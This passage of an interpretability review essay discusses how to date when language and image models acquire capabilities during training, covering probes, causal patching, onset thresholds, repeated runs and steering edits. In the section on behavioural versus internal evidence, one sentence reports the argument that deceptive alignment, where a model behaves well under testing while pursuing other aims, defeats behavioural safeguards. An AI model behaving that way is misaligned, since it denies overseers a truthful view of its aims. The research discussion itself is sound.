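The two-name task shows why a causal effect before the behavioural onset may not mean that the final mechanism was already partly in place. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at one position at a time with random numbers of the same overall size. The table shows how much this changed the right name's score relative to the repeated name's in the 160-million-parameter model.

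| Position | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| The right name | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Activations at all four positions already affected the output at step 2,000, when the model chose the right name less than a third of the time. Dating the mechanism by the first effect of any kind would therefore place it at step 2,000 or earlier. But the activations at the second mention went from harming the answer to supporting it. The effect did not change direction at any other position, so a general change in how the model responds to damage is unlikely to explain the reversal.

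A model can also give right answers before it has the mechanism that researchers are looking for. Suppose it makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. It will complete "The bottle" correctly with "is", but it will choose "are" after "The label on the bottles". A test of short sentences would date agreement to when this shortcut appeared, and a probe for the grammatical subject would seem to lag behind behaviour. Sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number would show which one the model is using.

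A model can also switch from a general method to a narrower one. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning may occur only early in training, and that models rely less on induction heads once they have stored a task in their weights. A model may then get the same answer from the prompt at one checkpoint and from memory at a later one, with no change in its score.

### When the threshold reverses the order

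Even with perfect measurements and a checkpoint at every step, the order can depend on the threshold. Suppose a probe's score rises linearly from step 0 to step 10,000, while the behavioural score stays at zero until step 6,000 and then rises linearly to its final value at step 8,000.

| Share of final value | Probe onset | Behavioural onset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,000 | 6,200 | Probe leads by 5,200 steps |
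| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 7,000 | Probe leads by 2,000 steps |
| 75 per cent | 7,500 | 7,500 | No lag |
| 90 per cent | 9,000 | 7,800 | Behaviour leads by 1,200 steps |

If each score is dated by when it reaches a share *q* of its final value, the probe leads by 6,000 − 8,000*q* steps, and a negative result means that behaviour leads. One researcher could use 50 per cent and report that the information came first, while another could use 90 per cent and report that the behaviour did. Both would be correct, because the probe's score started to rise first and the behavioural score finished rising first.

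Researchers should publish the curves for both measures and give the lag between them at a range of thresholds, say from 10 to 90 per cent. If the order changes within that range, they should report which measure began to change first and which finished first, and not claim a single order.

Using the same percentage for both measures doesn't make them equivalent, because half of a probe's final score isn't the same amount of learning as half of a behavioural score. A stricter test requires the order to hold for every pair of thresholds between 10 and 90 per cent, so one measure must reach 90 per cent before the other reaches 10 per cent. The invented example fails because the probe's rise from 10 to 90 per cent begins before the behavioural rise and ends after it. OLMo 3 passes easily, because after 8.4 billion tokens the probe had made almost 99 per cent of its total gain over the untrained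 network while the model's answers were still at chance. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model also passes, since a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly when the model's choice of verb was at chance.

Dates based on a share of the final value also depend on when training stops. In the invented run, the probe reaches 90 per cent of its final value at step 9,000 and the run ends at step 10,000. If the run ended at step 9,000 instead, the probe would pass 90 per cent of its new final value at step 8,100, and behaviour would lead the probe by 300 steps rather than 1,200.

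### What repeated runs add

If the two orders are equally likely in each run, a predicted order will appear in all five runs with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32. If the researchers would have reported either order, the probability that all five runs match is 1/16.

This makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't weaken the others. A probe that is more sensitive than the behavioural test will be more sensitive in every run. The early collapse in rank came before Billa's hard tasks in all 54 cases, and more runs would only have added cases with the same order.

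Repetition is more informative when the runs differ. Dahiya and Blondin found the same fall below chance on the two-name task in nine further runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights. The size of the fall is stronger evidence than the number of runs, because the lowest of many noisy scores will usually be a little under 50 per cent by luck. The lowest scores here averaged 27.7 per cent, which is too low for luck to be a likely explanation.

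When He and colleagues probed the word weights of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 19 of their 35 categories became readable at step 256. All 35 measurements come from one training run, with the same starting weights, data order and learning rate, so they can't be treated as independent confirmations. The researchers found similar timing in the 1-billion-parameter model, which is better evidence that the timing is general. But they didn't repeat the random-data and shuffled-label controls there, so they haven't ruled out that the probes were succeeding by themselves in that model.

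### Moving one onset

A common cause can make two events occur in the same order, and even with the same lag, in every run, so testing whether one depends on the other requires changing when one occurs and checking whether the timing of the other changes too.

Suppose an attention pattern normally forms at step 3,000 and an ability appears at step 5,000. Researchers then delay the pattern until step 6,000. If the two develop independently, the ability should still appear at step 5,000, before the pattern forms. If the ability needs the pattern and then another 2,000 steps of training, it should appear at step 8,000.

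Testing several delays is better than testing one, because the model may have another way to learn. The table includes a possible second way to learn, which needs no attention pattern but takes until step 9,000.

| Pattern forms at | Separate timetables | Ability needs the pattern | Ability has a second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (no delay) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
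| 6,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |

If the researchers tested only one delay, to step 6,000, the last two columns would look the same, and they might wrongly conclude that the ability can't develop without the pattern.

The change has to affect the event itself, not just its measurement. A larger probe might move the probe onset from step 4,000 to step 2,000, but the network and its behaviour would be the same. Researchers also have to check that the change hasn't slowed learning in general. An unrelated ability that appears equally late would be a warning sign.

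Chen and colleagues' experiment suppressing syntactic attention is much better evidence than the original order of events that this attention structure triggers grammatical ability. Biderman and colleagues treat the experiment as confirmation, which is a little too strong because the penalty used to suppress syntactic attention also discouraged attention to nearby words.

### Neurons left over from early training

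Even if learning depends on an early event, that event may not become part of the final ability. The best example is the research on image networks that Chen and colleagues cite in support of their own experiment. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into classes such as breeds of dog. They scored how strongly each neuron favoured one class:

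selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

Neurons' selectivity for single classes rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell to a lower level in the first three of the network's four main blocks of layers and settled there, but it stayed high in the last block. Someone who looked only at the order of events might conclude that the network first develops neurons specialised in single classes and then builds on them to recognise those classes.

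Ablation suggests otherwise for the first three blocks. In the finished network, removing their most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones. Removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in the first and third blocks, but still less than removing random ones. In the last block, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, as we would expect from layers that have to produce a class.

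To test whether the early rise in selectivity mattered for learning, Ranadive and colleagues penalised it in the network's first three blocks. A strong penalty from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy, but when the same penalty began at the end of the first epoch or later, the network did about as well as an ordinary one. They conclude that class-selective neurons are critical early in training and that those in the finished network are a vestige of that period.

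The second conclusion is better supported than the first. A strong penalty on selectivity could disrupt learning in a network with random weights for reasons unrelated to selectivity, while a network already trained for an epoch might simply be more robust. Strongly encouraging selectivity in the first few epochs was also harmful, and both penalizing and encouraging it temporarily biased the network's answers towards too few classes. A good control would disturb the early activations by a similar amount without changing selectivity. The word "critical" is also too strong if it suggests permanent harm. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs.

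Biderman and colleagues cite these neurons as a warning for interpretability research. Neurons that respond to a single class are easy to understand, so they looked like a promising way to explain how trained networks work. Studying training revealed that many of them are a side effect of how the network started learning.

### Why edits came early in one study and failed in another

Park and colleagues found that edits worked about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts did. Xun found that pushing activations along a readable direction hardly ever worked, even after the models' own answers had improved. The two experiments had little in common, though their results seem to conflict if read as general claims about when networks become controllable.

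| | Park and colleagues | Xun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small image generator | Language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Task | Draw an unseen combination of colour and size | Favour the right answer in controlled contrasts |
| What the edit changed | The vector that carries the request | Activations at one layer inside the network |
| Direction of the edit | Strong blue, and away from large size | The direction a probe used to read the answer |
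| Sign of success | A classifier recognised a small blue circle | The answer's score moved more than with random pushes |

The place and direction of the edit probably matter most. In the image model, the researchers edited the vector through which every request reaches the rest of the network. Training had taught the later layers to respond to changes in that vector, so the edit was more like giving the model a clearer request. Pythia's training did not similarly require its later layers to respond to the direction that Xun fitted afterwards to separate two sets of labels.

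Xun describes his push as deliberately the weakest and most transparent kind of steering. He says a null result doesn't mean steering is impossible, and he makes no claim about weight edits or trained interventions. He still draws the broad practical lesson that a probe which reads the answer reliably near the start of training may give no control over the model at the end. His results support this only for edits along the probe's own direction.

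Swapping the methods would show whether the conflict comes from the choice of steering direction or from a difference between image models and language models. Researchers could fit a probe to the image model's internal layers, push along its direction, and compare the effect with random pushes at each checkpoint. They could also steer Pythia along the difference between its activations on clear and ambiguous versions of the same question. If the probe's direction failed in both models and the direction taken from the prompts worked in both, the choice of direction would explain the conflict.

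### Should behaviour or internal evidence set the date?

There is a strong case for dating a capability by behaviour alone, because people use a model's outputs and can be helped or harmed by them. Anyone with access to the model can also repeat a behavioural test, whereas an internal date depends on the choice of layer, probe and controls. If readable information were enough to date a capability, OLMo 3 would have begun to acquire the ability to locate a disturbance before its first training step.

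Those who want internal evidence to count reply, as Lam-Muir does, that a test score measures what a model expresses, not what is available inside it. Park and colleagues compare their image model to a bilingual person who usually speaks only one of her languages. Such a person already knows the other language before someone first addresses her in it. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural safeguards are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or testing while pursuing other aims. In that case, anyone who waited for the behaviour to appear would discover the problem too late.

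The two sides disagree less when behaviour includes responses to unusual prompts. The bilingual person would answer if someone spoke to her in her other language, which is a behavioural test. Tests with exaggerated prompts date the image model's ability to about step 6,000 without looking inside the model. A strict behaviourist can accept that date and still reject one based only on a probe.

When only a probe succeeds, the behavioural side has the better argument, because the result doesn't establish that the model can do the task. It may still justify looking harder for a prompt that works, or serve as a warning. Lam-Muir himself accepts that neither behaviour nor a successful probe identifies the computation that training produced.

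Internal evidence should decide when the model began to do the task the way it does now. A behavioural score can't establish this if an early shortcut and a later mechanism give the same answers. A probe can't either, unless the model's output depends on what the probe reads. The date for a claim about a mechanism should come from interventions at successive checkpoints, even if the behavioural score was already high thousands of steps earlier.
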